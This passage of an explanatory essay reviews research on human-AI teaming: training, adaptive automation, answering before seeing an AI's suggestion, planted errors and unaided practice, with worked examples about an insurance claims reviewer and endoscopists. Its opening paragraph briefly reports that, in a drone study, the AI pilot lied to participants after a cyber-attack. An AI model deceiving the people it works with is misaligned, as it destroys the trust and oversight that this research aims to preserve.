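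Among people who had calibration training, agreement with "I trusted the pilot" hardly changed between the first and last missions. The researchers take this to mean that people had realistic expectations. But people answered the last questionnaire after the cyber-attack, when they had been lied to, so their steady trust may not have been well calibrated. Better calibration could not have helped much anyway, because only the pilot could steer and the humans had to work with it or give up.

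Both kinds of training required only small changes to the ordinary programme, so coordination training was an easy improvement to make. To prepare for equipment failures, a team might need *perturbation training*, which disrupts its routine so that it has to find new ways to coordinate. Johnson and colleagues note that this has worked for all-human teams.

The National Academies' committee also discusses *cross-training*, in which members learn each other's jobs. A navigator who had flown the drone for an hour would know better what the pilot needs and when it is behaving oddly. *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues) reviewed 192 articles and found cross-training promising, along with "co-learning" by people and AI, but the studies' methods differed too much to draw clear conclusions.

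People may also need guidance on when to use an AI. In Lange, Zhang and colleagues' *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, people learned an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI agent. Those who received early guidance on using its help later worked with it much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace. *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* reports that all 11 people who had guided training used the AI in later tests. But regular use is good only if people also learn when to refuse the AI's help, so training should include cases in which the AI is wrong.

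It is unclear how much the AI should help newcomers at the start, according to *TG of the Month*, an article from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's training group. A lot of early help lets newcomers contribute on their first day, but it may also take away practice they need.

Training with one AI may be out of date after that AI's next update. General teamwork skills should last longer, and the experiment in *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) tested whether people can efficiently learn such skills for working with AI agents. Teams can also learn on the job. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends after-action reviews, in which a team examines what happened and then updates both the AI and the team's rules for when a person should step in. These reviews would give people some of the feedback they miss when nobody notices an AI's mistake at the time.

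### Dividing the work as demand changes

The software in the Army study is an example of *adaptive automation*, which takes over tasks when a person is overloaded and returns them when she has too little to do. In principle, this prevents both missed signals and boredom. A real system would have to estimate workload from signs such as heart rate, pupil size and the demands of the task. These signs are noisy and differ between people, so Vogl and colleagues instead calculated workload from the tasks their software had set. Their results therefore do not show how well a system would work if it misjudged someone's workload.

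Returning a task to people for a while can also make them better at monitoring the automation later. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor automated engine gauges while doing two other flight tasks by hand. In the first 40 minutes, everyone missed most of the automation's failures. Some participants then took over the engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

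That is a large benefit for ten minutes' work, but the experiment involved only 90 minutes of flying. It is unclear how long the improvement lasts or how often people would need to take over. Handoffs also carry risks. Someone who gets a task back without warning needs time to find out what has happened, and requiring people to approve every handoff adds work when they are busiest.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

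People who must answer before seeing the AI's answer cannot simply copy it. They also practise the whole task, including the parts the AI could do for them, and notice when their answer differs from the AI's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people who used a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. Because the main result combines the three designs, it supports slowing people down in general more strongly than it supports having them decide first.

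Answering first may also make people defend a wrong answer. The trivia teams often did this when one of their AI agents agreed with them. An employer that introduces this rule should therefore measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

The rule also takes time. Suppose a radiologist needs four minutes to read a scan alone and two minutes if she sees the AI's marks from the start. Reading every scan alone first would cost her at least two extra minutes per scan, which is all the time the AI saves. If she did this for one scan in five, chosen at random, it would cost an average of

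0.2 × 2 minutes = 24 seconds per scan

She would get less practice, but the hospital would have a regular record of how well she reads scans without help. A fall in her scores could then prompt more practice.

### Planted errors

People watch less closely when they rarely find anything wrong. An employer can plant errors in an AI's work so that there is more to find, and then tell people which ones they missed. Airports do the same by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

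Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether experiencing an aid's failures during training makes people less complacent. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the aid's rare failures in training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses. Complacency decreased but did not disappear. The experiment does not show how long the effect would last in a job where the aid hardly ever fails.

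Suppose that of every 1,000 claims the AI assesses, 20 contain real errors, and Rosa's insurance company adds 20 more claims with planted errors. Rosa then sees an error about once in 25 claims instead of once in 50. The company can also measure how many planted errors she catches, which it can't do for real errors because nobody counts the ones she misses. But if she catches 8 of the 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, so the company would need several months of results to tell whether she was getting worse.

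Planted errors can also distort trust. In Guo and Yang's model, with the same weights as before, Rosa's trust would settle at 95% if she noticed only the AI's own errors, all 20 of them. If she noticed all 40 and took them for the AI's, it would settle at

0.961 × 20 ÷ (0.961 × 20 + 0.039 × 50) = 91%

The company would avoid this by telling her promptly which errors it planted. It also has to remove every planted error before it pays a claim, and if the planted errors look artificial, she will learn to recognise only artificial errors.

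### Practice without the AI

Regular work without the AI should preserve skills that people would otherwise stop using. The best evidence comes from Casner and colleagues, who found that the airline pilots they tested had less trouble flying by hand, which most still practised, than navigating by radio beacon, which none did. No trial appears to have randomly assigned professionals to different amounts of unaided practice and tested their skills months later.

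Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to maintain skill. In the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell although the endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without AI. If they had begun to search less carefully, more of the same work would not have helped unless somebody told them what they were missing. Practice should therefore include feedback and cover the skill people would need if the AI failed.

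Unaided practice can harm other people. If a hospital turned off its colonoscopy AI for 100 of every 1,000 examinations, it would miss growths in about eight patients, going by the average gain of 8.1 percentage points in the randomised trials. Suppose this practice prevented a six-point drop in what endoscopists could find alone. To make up for those eight patients through outages alone, the AI would have to be unavailable for another

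8.1 ÷ 0.06 = 135 examinations

Few hospitals would tolerate a system that failed so often. Nobody has shown that the practice makes endoscopists better at catching the AI's mistakes, though it might be worthwhile if it did. Recorded examinations are a better way to practise, because they require only the endoscopists' time and the right answers are already known. They don't give practice in steering the camera, but endoscopists still do that themselves when they use AI.

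### When one remedy undermines another

An AI that is good at flagging uncertain cases can weaken the skill people need to catch the errors it doesn't flag. Suppose Rosa's AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims and flags 100 claims as uncertain, which contain 40 of the errors. If she reads only those 100, she does a tenth of the work and can catch up to 80% of the errors. But she stops reading the other 900 claims, which contain the remaining ten errors, and may gradually forget what a normal claim looks like.

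The obvious solution is for Rosa to read some of the unflagged claims as well, to maintain her skill and check whether the AI's confidence can still be trusted. If she read 90 of the 900, she would find only one error on average, so the company's results would hardly improve. A manager who judges her by the errors she catches per hour will be tempted to end these extra checks.

Remedies can also conflict because trust and performance are different goals. In the drone experiment, the teams that recovered best from the AI's failures were not the ones that trusted it most at the end. A company that used a trust survey to choose between the two kinds of training would have picked calibration training, which did not measurably improve mission performance.

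More information can distract people from the work it is meant to support. The Army averages do not show that this happened, but an extra panel still takes time to read, and a pilot in trouble may not have time for the AI's reasons. The AI could show only its next action and any urgent warning, and give its reasons when the pilot asks. The pilot would then have less to read, but would have to suspect a problem before asking for the reasons.

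Voluntary handoffs have a similar weakness. They keep people involved, but an overloaded or unconscious pilot cannot approve one. Vogl and colleagues would therefore reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, and would have the software give a clear reason and let the pilot quickly take back control. The software would then determine what counts as an emergency, so a false alarm could take control from a pilot who was handling the situation well.
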